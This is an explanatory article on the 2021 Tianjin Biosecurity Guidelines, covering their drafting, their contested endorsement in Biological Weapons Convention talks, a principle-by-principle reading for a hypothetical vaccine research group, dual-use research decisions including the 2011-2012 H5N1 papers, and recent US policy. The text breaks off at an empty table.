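# The Ten Principles of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines and What They Ask of Scientists

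## What the guidelines are, whom they address and what force they have

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists ("the guidelines") are ten principles for preventing the misuse of biological research, especially its use for weapons. Three organisations wrote them in the first half of 2021: Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The text is about two pages long.

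The guidelines are voluntary. They bind a scientist only when a university, company, funder, journal or government takes some of their content into its own rules. They have no signatories, no penalties and no body that checks compliance. They use "should" and "are encouraged to" for what scientists do, never "must" or "shall". The preamble only encourages scientists, institutions and governments to "incorporate elements" of the guidelines, so an institution could take four of the ten principles, rewrite them and leave out the rest.

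The guidelines are a basis for writing codes of conduct, not a finished code. A code of conduct states how members of a profession or institution should behave, and can range from aspirations to enforceable terms of employment. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* gives the guidelines' purpose as developing new codes and supplementing or updating old ones. Someone who ignores the guidelines is open to criticism, but a disciplinary case needs a rule that an employer, funder or legislature has adopted.

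### The basic terms, and what the treaty already bans

Much biological research is dual-use, meaning that scientists do it for a good purpose but someone else could use its results, methods or materials to do harm. Work on how an animal virus gains the ability to infect people, for instance, helps health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone make one. The hard decisions concern a small part of this research, called dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could misuse directly and with serious consequences.

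Biosecurity means measures against the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of biological materials, knowledge and equipment. Biosafety means measures against accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Logging who opens a freezer is a biosecurity measure, filtering a laboratory's exhaust air is a biosafety measure, and a locked door serves both purposes. The guidelines mainly concern biosecurity. Their closing statement focuses on "the prevention of intentional misuse of bioscience research", but calls the prevention of unintentional harm "equally important and closely intertwined". Some of the guidelines' promoters draw the boundary less sharply. In *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*, Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) of Tianjin University also write about guarding against accidental misuse. But the ten principles contain no rules on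 spills, protective clothing or containment levels, so a laboratory that wants such rules also needs a biosafety manual.

The guidelines build on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty, in force since 1975, that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The BWC defines what is forbidden by its purpose rather than by listing organisms or techniques. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that this rule, called the general purpose criterion, prohibits everything relevant to the treaty unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a culture of a dangerous bacterium that would be illegal in a weapons programme. The criterion also covers undiscovered pathogens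 and toxins.

The ban forbids deliberately making a weapon, but it gives very little guidance to a researcher with a peaceful purpose whose results someone else might misuse. Most readers of the guidelines will be in that situation.

The treaty also places its duties on states, and leaves each state to make rules for the people and laboratories under its control. In a text the United Nations issued in 2011, BWC members call on one another to apply such measures within their territory and, where their constitutions allow, to their nationals abroad. The measures should also prevent unauthorised people from accessing or removing biological agents and toxins in laboratories and in transit. Each country decides which agents need a licence, who vets the staff and how to punish a breach. A scientist has to know that national law first, since it applies whether or not anyone has adopted the guidelines.

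### Who counts as a scientist

The guidelines use the word "scientists" far more broadly than people ordinarily do. A footnote defines them as "practitioners engaged in work that includes biological science", including people in funding, education and training, in research and development in the public and private sectors, and in the planning, management, dissemination and oversight of projects. The full text, including the footnote, is annexed to China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a working paper for BWC members.

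The footnote defines scientists by the work they do, whatever their degree or job title. The term therefore includes a foundation officer who awards virology grants, a lecturer, a manager at a biotechnology firm, a life sciences journal editor and a member of the committee that reviews risky experiments. Under principle 6, for example, the foundation officer and the manager should receive regular ethical training, as should the postdoc.

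The guidelines are less clear about whom they cover in borderline cases. A software engineer who maintains a database of gene sequences probably does "work that includes biological science", but a firm that sells centrifuges to any buyer probably does not. An institution that depends on people in borderline roles would do well to name them in its own code.

One official version of the guidelines contains all ten principles but omits the footnote that defines "scientists". Zhang (2021) sent this version to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, for circulation as General Assembly document A/76/346. Without the footnote, readers would naturally take "scientists" to mean researchers. Principle 9 would still cover funding and regulatory bodies because it applies to institutions, but readers could easily overlook individual teachers,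 managers and reviewers. Anyone writing a code should start from the text with the footnote.

### How the text came about

Scientific academies and governments had been discussing codes for biologists for about fifteen years before the three organisations began to write the guidelines. In 2005 IAP published its Statement on Biosecurity ("the 2005 academies' statement"), which set out five principles for codes of conduct, and more than 60 national academies endorsed the statement. In 2006 the BWC's Sixth Review Conference recognised the importance of codes of conduct and called on member states to encourage their adoption. At these conferences, normally held every five years, member states review the treaty and make decisions by consensus.

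China proposed a model code in 2015, with Pakistan as co-sponsor, and in 2016 the two countries submitted a draft written by experts at Tianjin University ("the 2016 draft code") to the Eighth Review Conference. China wanted the conference either to decide on developing such a code or to let later meetings discuss and approve one. The conference could not agree on a programme of work for the following years, and the proposal moved on to the treaty's expert meetings, with a follow-up paper in 2018. That June, the Chinese foreign ministry, Tianjin University and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, its small secretariat, held a workshop in Tianjin. At the workshop, according to Wang and colleagues, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the BWC's annual meetings, suggested naming the proposal after the city.

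The present text dates from 2021. Starting that January, the three organisations revised the 2016 draft code, drawing also on the 2005 academies' statement and the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a 2015 text for chemists. They presented drafts to outside experts in online workshops on 8 April and 26 May. Sources differ on how many people were consulted. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* gives 21 experts from 15 countries, Wang and colleagues give more than 20 scientists from 16 countries, and Zhang gives scientists from 21 countries, which may be a mistaken reference to the 21 experts. The Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department supported the work.

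The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021. One of its committees reviewed the text, and its steering committee then approved it on behalf of the member academies. The partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* encourages those academies to spread the guidelines and work them into national and institutional codes.

I would not read too much into this endorsement.

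IAP's endorsement of the guidelines was hardly independent, because IAP had helped to write them and its coordinator, Peter McGrath, drafted and edited parts of the text. A committee gave the endorsement on the academies' behalf, so a country's membership of IAP does not show that its academy has adopted the guidelines or acted on them.

### Standing among the BWC's member states

China sought the backing of governments from the start, since they can write the guidelines into regulations and grant conditions, while academies can only recommend them. The Hague Ethical Guidelines had the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the chemical weapons treaty. The BWC has no comparable organisation, so the Review Conference was the obvious place to seek support. The Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* describes the aim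 of winning endorsement at the Ninth Review Conference, which the pandemic had delayed from November 2021 to 2022.

In April 2022, China and Pakistan formally asked the conference, in a working paper that Brazil co-sponsored, to endorse the guidelines and encourage everyone concerned to incorporate elements of them voluntarily. They also proposed that members share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report the results to the Tenth Review Conference. This would have created a shared record of who uses the guidelines and how; such records are still scarce.

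The United States also argued for endorsement at the conference, but the conference did not endorse the guidelines. Members could not reach consensus on the article-by-article review, the part of the final document in which earlier conferences had recorded their shared interpretation of the treaty, so they dropped it. CBW Events reported at the time that the remaining text dealt mainly with annual meetings and the creation of a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. Because members dropped the whole review, the lack of endorsement is poor evidence of what they thought of the guidelines.

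The guidelines came up again in the BWC Working Group, which is open to all member states and also decides by consensus. Paragraph 9 of the *Draft final report of the Working Group*, dated 1 October 2025, would have had states "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use. Paragraph 8 encouraged voluntary codes in general without naming any. That same month, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged all stakeholders to draw on the guidelines and announced a November workshop with Malaysia in Guangzhou on biosafety, biosecurity and implementing the BWC in Southeast Asia.

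Most of the argument since then has been over which verb states should use for the guidelines. In diplomatic texts, states that "endorse" a document put their own authority behind it, and states that "welcome" it express approval. Those that "acknowledge" it show less approval, and those that "take note" of it usually express no opinion.

By the time the Working Group read through its draft on 8 December 2025, the United States had changed its position. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that the United States could not agree to a paragraph endorsing the Tianjin guidelines without mentioning any others. Guthrie gives this as an example of how domestic political change affects what countries say in Geneva. Taken at face value, the objection was to singling out one text, so a longer list of models might have resolved it.

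By August 2026 the wording in the draft had been weakened to "acknowledge", and the United States wanted the sentence deleted. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran preferred "take note", while Russia opposed the US position, though only "tangentially". China pointed out that earlier text had used "endorse" and said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. States took these positions on 17 August, and Guthrie's reports on the rest of the session mention no settlement. The secretariat circulated the seventh revision of the draft on 27 August, with 93.5 per cent of the text agreed either formally or in informal talks. That agreement is provisional, because states may go back on any paragraph if the whole report fails.

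The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and runs until 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for urgent action to strengthen the treaty in a video message to the meeting. If delegates agree on a report, it will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 for a decision. Without agreement, any sentence on the guidelines will be lost along with the report. A favourable sentence would give a national academy or a biosafety officer a better argument for adopting the guidelines, but none of the verbs in dispute would oblige a laboratory to follow them.

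## What each of the ten principles asks a scientist or institution to do

The guidelines set out ten principles, each a short numbered paragraph with a title. The drafters' slides, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, list them beside three headings: scientists' general responsibilities, their specific responsibilities throughout the research process, and the responsibilities of institutions. For a research team, principles 1, 2 and 6 matter before the work starts, principles 3, 4 and 5 during it, and principles 7 and 8 once there are results. Principles 9 and 10 apply throughout.

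Suppose a university group, including a leader and a doctoral student, is developing a vaccine against a cattle disease. A public funder pays for the work, and the university employs the staff and owns the building. Nobody involved means any harm, but the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) regards vaccine research as inherently dual-use because it involves pathogens. WOAH's *Guidelines for responsible conduct in veterinary research* (2024) also count vaccines among the most valuable defences against infectious disease, so abandoning the project is not an obvious answer.

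### How strong the wording is

Most sentences in the guidelines state what scientists or institutions "should" do. Principles 1 and 4 instead use "have a responsibility", which sounds stronger but carries no further consequences. The weakest wording, "are encouraged to", appears in principles 2 and 10. Someone who doesn't do something that is only encouraged has not fallen short of the guidelines.

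How much a principle demands depends largely on the verb that follows "should". Scientists should "be aware" of possible misuse (principles 3 and 7), and reading a leaflet might be enough for that. They should "strive to prevent" misconduct (principle 3), which requires effort. They should also "put in place" oversight mechanisms (principle 5), and this requires the mechanisms to exist. The most demanding duty in the text requires a result: institutions should "ensure" that nobody uses their expertise, equipment and facilities for harm (principle 9).

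Translations can mislead readers about how strongly the principles are worded. The UN's French version, Zhang's *Lettre datée du 23 septembre 2021, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2021), mostly uses "doivent" (must) but switches to "devraient" (should) for education and training, for no apparent reason. The Spanish version, Zhang's *Carta de fecha 23 de septiembre de 2021 dirigida al Secretario General* (2021), uses the softer "deberían" (should) throughout. Neither translation changes what the guidelines call for, because the UN copy lists Chinese and English as the original languages. The Chinese and English texts differ on principles 4, 6 and 9, and neither takes precedence over the other.

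Xue Yang, a law professor at Tianjin University, distinguishes three kinds of code in *全球生物安全治理中的科学家行为准则探究* (2024). Aspirational codes state ideals and rely on conscience, educational codes add specific advice, and enforceable codes define acceptable conduct and usually rely on national law. By these definitions, principle 1 is aspirational and principle 5 is mostly educational. None of the ten is enforceable as it stands, which fits the drafters' description of them as "baseline ethical principles" (Gronvall, Wang and colleagues, *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, 2022).

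### Before the work: principles 1, 2 and 6

Under principle 1 (Ethical Standards), scientists should respect human life and "relevant social ethics", which the text does not define. They also have a special responsibility to use the biosciences for peaceful purposes, promote a culture of responsible conduct and guard against malicious misuse, including harm to the environment. Much of this is a matter of attitude, so there will always be little evidence for it. The leader of the vaccine group can at least write into the grant proposal what the vaccine is for, who would benefit, and how someone could use the work to harm people, livestock or wildlife. The funder can ask for this passage. The student, who probably did not choose the project, should read it and feel free to question it.

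Compliance with Principle 2 (Laws and Norms) is easier to check. Scientists should know and observe the national laws, international instruments and norms that apply to their research, including those on the prohibition of biological weapons. (The French version mistakenly has "armes chimiques", chemical weapons.) *Responsibilities or Requirements*, an article on how to raise dual-use issues with scientists, distinguishes what scientists "must" do under treaties and national laws from what they "should" do under the norms of their profession. Principle 2 uses "should" for both, so a student reading a code that copied it word for word could think that a permit is optional. It would be safer to list the legal duties separately and write "must".

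The vaccine group's leader needs a current list of the permits for holding the pathogen, using animals and shipping samples, with the name of the person responsible for each. The student needs to know which permit conditions affect their work. The national veterinary service is a sensible place to ask, since WOAH (2025) gives these services a role in shaping and carrying out national biosafety and biosecurity rules.

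Principle 2 also encourages scientists and their professional bodies to help develop legislation. Responding to a public consultation on new rules would be consistent with this. In August 2026, for example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a draft biosafety policy covering all biohazards, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

Under Principle 6 (Education and Training), scientists and their professional associations should keep the scientific community "well versed" in laws, international obligations and norms. Scientists should also receive ethical training "on a regular basis". The text sets no interval, so each institution has to choose one, but a single lecture at the start of a doctorate is not enough. Wang and colleagues want this education to begin at university and continue through a scientist's career. Group leaders need it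 as much as students do, and the World Health Organization (WHO) expects laboratory leaders to keep up their own training in biosafety, biosecurity and the ethics of dual-use work.

A university's existing research ethics teaching may not cover biosecurity. US graduate programmes with NIH funding must teach the responsible conduct of research. According to *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, the required topics include data fabrication and conflicts of interest but not biosecurity.

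Training should also "consider the input" of experts from several fields, including the social and human sciences, so that researchers better understand the implications of their work. A historian of weapons programmes could tell the vaccine group how earlier governments recruited ordinary microbiologists, and a sociologist might know why farmers distrust a vaccination campaign. Under the English wording, these experts need only comment on the syllabus, but in the Chinese text, Zhang's *2021年9月23日中国常驻联合国代表给秘书长的信* (2021), they deliver the training themselves. Having them teach would probably improve the training, but it is harder to staff. London Metropolitan University's *"Major improvement" needed in biosecurity education of life scientists, say experts* (2022) reports a shortage of people with expertise in the humanities and ethics.

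The content can be simple. *Education and Awareness-Raising*, a resource for lecturers, suggests having students apply WOAH's veterinary guidelines to a case study, weigh its risks and benefits, and look for ways to reduce the risks. The vaccine group could do this with its own project in an afternoon. The audience doesn't have to be biologists. *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers* (Xue, 2023) describes Tianjin University's courses on biosafety ethics and legislation as offered to 1,200 students. Those courses have drawn people from law, architecture and microelectronics. The records to keep are the syllabus, the names of outside contributors and dated attendance lists. Written answers to a case study are better still, since attendance lists record only who was present.

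### During the work: principles 3, 4 and 5

Principle 3 (Responsible Conduct of Research) covers research integrity and the misuse of biology, which an institution should treat separately. Scientists should promote integrity and strive to prevent misconduct, such as inventing data or copying someone else's work. They should also know that others could use biology to develop weapons, and "measures should be taken" against the misuse or harmful effects of biological products, data, expertise and equipment.

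These problems call for different safeguards. If the doctoral student invents results to make the vaccine look effective, that is misconduct, but the results may be useless to someone building a weapon. If the student does flawless work and then sends samples to a stranger who asks for them, the student may not have broken any integrity rules. A university's plagiarism policy therefore addresses only half of principle 3. Integrity rules also tend to be far more specific. A guide from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, *负责任研究行为规范指引* (2023), forbids researchers to plagiarise, buy or ghostwrite grant applications, or to have generative AI write them directly. Principle 3 contains nothing so definite on either subject.

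A worse defect is that the sentence about measures names nobody to take them. The Chinese text has no subject there either, although a reader could carry "scientists" over from the start of the paragraph. In the vaccine project, the leader could easily assume that the university controls access to the freezer, while the university assumes that the leader does. Principle 9 partly fixes this by making institutions answerable for their expertise, equipment and facilities. But it covers biological products and data only through a general duty to monitor and reduce risks, and cultures and data files are what a thief would most likely want. An institution's own code should therefore name a person responsible for each of the four items. The evidence would be an inventory and an access list with that person's name on them, kept separately from the data records and complaints procedure used for research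 integrity.

Principle 4 (Respect for Research Participants), which has little to do with weapons, makes scientists responsible for protecting the welfare of human and non-human participants and applying the "highest ethical standards". The text does not specify whose standards apply, so in practice local review committees decide. NIH describes committees for biosafety, human research and animal care as the pillars of institutional oversight in the United States. An American vaccine group would need the animal committee's approval for its work with cattle, and might need the human-research committee's approval if it collected information about farmers. The approval letters, animal care records and any consent forms are the evidence of compliance.

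The Chinese text refers to protecting participants' "rights" instead of their welfare, as does a later Chinese version, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *科学家生物安全行为准则天津指南* (2023). The difference is small for people but could be large for cattle, since a trial that ends with killing the animals may meet a high welfare standard yet is hard to reconcile with a right to life.

Most of the practical work falls under principle 5 (Research Process Management). Scientists should identify and manage potential risks and consider biosecurity concerns "at all stages" of research. They and their institutions should establish oversight mechanisms, operating rules, and a culture of safety and security. "At all stages" is probably the easiest phrase in the guidelines to test, since a group that assessed risks only when it applied for its grant has not followed principle 5.

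WOAH describes in more detail what an assessment should contain. The assessment runs from the proposal through the experiments and analysis to publication, and researchers record their reasoning as well as their conclusions. They consider both accidental and intentional misuse. They also consider the consequences of not doing the research, which could be serious in the case of a vaccine. The balance of benefits and risks can change over time. In WOAH's view, the benefits of some risky vaccine research clearly outweighed the dangers while the cattle disease rinderpest was still spreading, but no longer clearly do now that it has been eradicated.

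In the vaccine group, the leader writes the risk assessment and sets dates to review it. The student will often be the first to see an unexpected result and needs to know beforehand whom to tell. WHO's laboratory biosecurity guidance includes templates for risk assessment and emergency response.

None of the ten principles tells scientists to report a concern or keep a record of it. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a paper on a Swiss initiative, analyses eight codes on the misuse of biology and lists "report and document risks" among the rules they propose. An institution using the guidelines should add this rule. It will also need to decide what level of risk should stop a project, because principle 5 sets no threshold.

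### After the work: principles 7 and 8

Under Principle 7 (Research Findings Dissemination), scientists should be aware of the risks that could follow from deliberate misuse of their research. When publishing, scientists and scientific journals should balance maximizing benefits with minimizing harm, though the text gives no method for weighing one against the other. WOAH expects publishers to make dual-use questions part of peer review and to avoid alarmism and hyperbole.

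Dissemination includes conference posters, preprints, shared data and the student's thesis as well as journal articles, and the leader and the student should check all of these before anyone outside the group sees them. The thesis needs particular care because the student usually cannot graduate without it. If part of the work might have to stay unpublished, the leader and the university should agree early on how that would affect the degree. A short dated note of who checked each item, what worried them and what they changed would be good evidence of these checks.

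Under principle 8 (Public Engagement on Science and Technology), scientists and scientific organisations should play an active role in helping the public understand the risks of biology as well as its benefits, so a press release about a promising vaccine would not be enough by itself. They should also communicate facts and address "concerns, uncertainties and misunderstandings". In the French version, they should remove all uncertainty ("lever toute incertitude"), which scientists cannot honestly promise to do.

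Before a field trial, the vaccine group's leader could meet local farmers and tell them what the group does not yet know about side effects, and who can halt the trial if something goes wrong. The student could help answer questions. The university could publish a plain account of how it reviews risky research, and the funder could explain why it thought the project worth paying for. WOAH wants the public to have information about risk reviews as well as benefits. Similarly, in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, Wendy Barclay, professor of infectious disease at Imperial College London, calls on funders, regulators and researchers to explain to the public the existing safety mechanisms for research on viruses with pandemic potential. This should not conflict with principle 7, because people can learn that a risk exists and who is monitoring it without learning how to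 exploit it.

The stated aim of principle 8 is to "maintain public trust", but candour about risks may lower that trust, at least for a while. The text does not specify which should take priority, though its emphasis on facts and uncertainties favours candour. An institution can show what it did by keeping the materials it used and recording the dates and audiences of its meetings and the questions people asked. Principle 8 also calls on scientists to advocate for peaceful and ethical uses of biology and work together against misuse, which a professional society can do more easily than a doctoral student.

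### Throughout: principles 9 and 10

Under principle 9 (Role of Institutions), research, funding and regulatory bodies should ensure that nobody uses their expertise, equipment and facilities for illegal, harmful or malicious purposes. They should also set up ways to monitor, assess and reduce risks in research and dissemination, and establish a training system for scientists. The UN's Chinese text omits the training system, but the later Chinese version restores it. Institutions should set one up in any case, because scientists should receive regular training under principle 6, which doesn't specify who provides it.

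A university should be judged on whether it took the precautions a careful institution would take, since it cannot guarantee that a determined employee will never misuse its equipment. For the vaccine project, those precautions include having someone other than the project leader review the risks. WOAH recommends that a single body review all of an institution's life science research, ideally for both biosafety and biosecurity, partly so that researchers don't have to take the same project to several committees. The university should also control access to its laboratories and run the training. Xue adds that scientists should be told whom to consult when they have a concern.

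Under principle 9, a funder should have its own procedure for spotting risks and cannot leave this to the university. It could require a risk assessment with each application, make later payments conditional on updates, and let the research group spend grant money on training. How much a funder should do depends partly on its role. WOAH holds that a funder that commissions research and helps design it shares responsibility with the researchers and their institution for identifying, assessing and managing dual-use risks.

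Principle 10 (International Cooperation) has the softest wording of the ten. It encourages scientists and institutions to cooperate internationally on peaceful uses of biology and to provide expertise and assistance against potential biosecurity threats. It uses "should" only in its middle sentence, about promoting opportunities to learn and to share good biosecurity practice. The later Chinese version, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also uses "should" about giving assistance, so a Chinese reader could see assistance as a firmer duty.

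The vaccine group might exchange training materials with a laboratory abroad or host a visiting student. If an unusual outbreak appeared in cattle, the group's leader could offer help to the veterinary services, which are responsible for detecting and reporting such outbreaks early, according to WOAH's account of the BWC. Before sending samples or data abroad, the group would have to check its permits under principle 2. A group that works only in its own country has not breached principle 10, but it should be ready to share what it has learned about biosecurity.

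### Duty-holders and evidence

The InterAcademy Partnership's infographic *How to prevent misuse of bioscience research?* (2022) asks readers whether their institution is "in compliance" with all of the guidelines. The guidelines don't require anyone to keep records, so the right-hand column below lists what an outsider could reasonably ask to see. A missing document is a reason to ask more questions before concluding that someone ignored a principle.

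| Principle | Duty-holder | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical Standards | Scientists | Statement of purpose and possible misuse in the proposal |
| 2. Laws and Norms | Scientists; professional bodies may help with legislation | Current list of rules and permits, with a named person for each |
| 3. Responsible Conduct of Research | Scientists for integrity and awareness; no one named for measures against misuse | Data records and misconduct procedure; separately, an inventory and access list |
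| 4. Respect for Research Participants | Scientists | Ethics approvals, animal care records, consent forms |
| 5. Research Process Management | Scientists and institutions | Dated risk assessments with updates; review decisions |
| 6. Education and Training | Scientists and professional associations | Syllabus, outside contributors, attendance dates, case-study answers |
| 7. Research Findings Dissemination | Scientists and journals | Dated note of checks before release; journal's review policy |
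| 8. Public Engagement on Science and Technology | Scientists and scientific organisations | Public materials that cover risks and uncertainties; record of questions and answers |
| 9. Role of Institutions | Research, funding and regulatory bodies | Review procedure, access controls, grant conditions, training programme |
| 10. International Cooperation | Scientists and institutions, mostly by encouragement | Exchanges, shared biosecurity practices, offers of assistance |

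## Deciding on dual-use research of concern under the guidelines

The guidelines never use the term "dual-use". Principle 3 refers to the "multiple applications" of biology and principle 9 to the "potential for misuse" of research, but neither separates dual-use research of concern from the much larger body of ordinary dual-use work. The guidance on hard cases is spread across four principles, which cover awareness of weapons uses (principle 3), attention to risk at all stages (principle 5), balance in publication (principle 7) and monitoring by institutions (principle 9). The guidelines do not list agents or experiments, set a risk threshold, provide a rule for when to stop or name a decision-maker.

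A scientist therefore has to find a definition of DURC elsewhere. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention*, quote the standard one. It covers life sciences research that, on current understanding, could yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply directly to create a significant threat to public health, agriculture, animals or the environment. "Directly" excludes results that would need much more development before anyone could misuse them, and "significant" excludes minor harm. Because the test depends on current understanding, a project can become DURC partway through. The definition sets no numerical thresholds, so careful reviewers can disagree about the same experiment.

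### The decisions a project requires

Suppose the cattle vaccine group unexpectedly finds that one of its modified strains spreads more easily between animals than the original. Principle 5 requires the group to assess this finding even though the funder has already approved the project, but the principles give no criteria for deciding whether it makes the work DURC. Many reviewers have used a list of seven classes of experiment from the Fink report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council. The list, reproduced in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022), includes making a vaccine ineffective, increasing a pathogen's transmissibility and altering its host range. The group's result falls into one of these classes, which is a reason for closer review but does not settle whether the work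 is DURC.

The guidelines lean towards starting or continuing research. Under principle 5, scientists manage risks "when they pursue the benefits" of research, and nothing in the text tells anyone to refuse a project. The 2005 academies' statement, reprinted in *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021), did tell scientists to refuse research with only harmful consequences. That rule hardly ever applies, because almost all dual-use research has some benefit. The code of Germany's Max Planck Society is stricter. It is the only one of the eight codes compared in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* that proposes refraining from research with disproportionate risks even when it is legal.

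The guidelines are more helpful on conditions, though scientists and institutions have to choose the oversight mechanisms themselves. One good model is the UK, where, according to Barclay, risk assessments for genetically engineered viruses list what researchers will do, what they will not do, and how they will respond to the unexpected. With such a list, the vaccine group would have known beforehand whether a more transmissible strain was off limits.

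Under principle 7, scientists and journals deciding on publication should balance benefit and harm, and should also communicate the benefits widely while minimizing the risks of publication. This seems to mildly support publishing a paper with its most sensitive details removed, but the text doesn't cover who may see those details or who would hold them. Scientific bodies also disagree about how to communicate such research. The Max Planck Society and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences would sometimes change how researchers communicate results, while Germany's main research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, stresses the importance of unrestricted communication.

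The biggest gap in the guidelines is the lack of a rule for settling disagreements. Principle 5 gives duties to scientists and institutions together, and principle 7 to scientists and journals together, with no order of precedence. If the vaccine group's leader wants to publish and the university objects, each can claim to be following the guidelines. Employment contracts, grant terms and national law will settle the matter. The 2018 version of China and Pakistan's draft came closer to naming a decision-maker because it called for independent risk review committees within institutions. The final text replaced these with "appropriate mechanisms and processes".

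### The H5N1 papers of 2011–2012

The best-known dispute of this kind began in late 2011, when two teams with NIH funding submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. It had no legal authority to block or change them, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

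In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that each journal publish its paper only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the security risk. Accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work were a secondary concern. The board's chair explained that the board did not intend to keep the information from people with a legitimate need for it, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Someone would therefore have had to decide who those people were.

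In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the experiments, but the pause lasted a year. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that a February meeting at WHO in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. Shinomiya and colleagues describe the participants as H5N1 researchers, so their support for publication is not very surprising.

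The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, the board voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision. The researchers had supplied additional data, and the board now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns also gave a more practical reason. Redaction could not work, he said, because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

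If the guidelines had existed, the researchers would have been expected to consider publication before the first experiment, because principle 5 applies at all stages of research. They were aware of the risks. Fouchier had already told an influenza conference that his result was "very bad news", but under principle 7 he should have weighed the risks of disclosure before that talk. Dutch law would also have been relevant under principle 2. The Dutch government treated the experimental data as subject to export controls, which Fouchier considered a restriction on academic freedom. Those controls were a firmer constraint than principle 7, under which he could have defended either publishing everything or withholding part of it.

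The journals' editors gave the papers special review, which is about as much as principle 7 requires of them. They could not have used the principle to decide which of the board's recommendations to accept, since the board weighed benefits against harms both times.

The guidelines would probably have made the most difference to NIH, since principle 9 applies to funders and covers dissemination as well as research. Before any work started, NIH could have agreed with the researchers on how to handle a dangerous result. Instead, the question came up after the experiments were finished and the papers written. Shinomiya and colleagues note that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of dual-use risk.

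NIH officials and their colleagues published seven criteria for funding such H5N1 work in 2013. These required, among other things, that the work address a question of high significance to public health, that there be no feasible, less risky way to answer it, and that researchers expect to share the information broadly. The last criterion moves the decision about publication to the funding stage, because a project should not be funded if nobody could safely publish its results. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute was not reassured and asked who makes the rules and who oversees them, which the Tianjin guidelines leave open.

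### Where the missing detail comes from

In September 2022, a year after the guidelines, WHO published a more detailed international document, the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. It covers biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research together, and includes values and principles, tools for putting them into practice, and checklists for the different parties involved. It is the obvious next document for an institution that needs more detail than principle 5 or 9 provides. But the framework is, like the guidelines, voluntary, and countries and institutions still have to set their own thresholds and choose who decides.

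Binding rules come from governments and funders. The United States has had particularly detailed rules and has changed them often. The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* counted research as DURC if it involved a listed agent, could be expected to produce a listed outcome, and met a version of the general definition. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy vastly expanded the lists and placed substantial new burdens on institutions. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

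The order also suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful). In June 2025 NIH began ending or suspending projects, using a short definition based on enhancing an agent's pathogenicity or transmissibility (reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety*, 2025). Huxiu, a Chinese news site, counts 40 suspended projects in its report on the US rules (2026), about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so the suspensions may have included much work that few people would call DURC.

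The replacement came in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and considers what the research could lead to instead. It applies to researchers and institutions that receive or seek federal funding for life sciences research. The table shows how the policy handles each decision and how much it still leaves to judgement.

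| Decision | US policy since July 2026 | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
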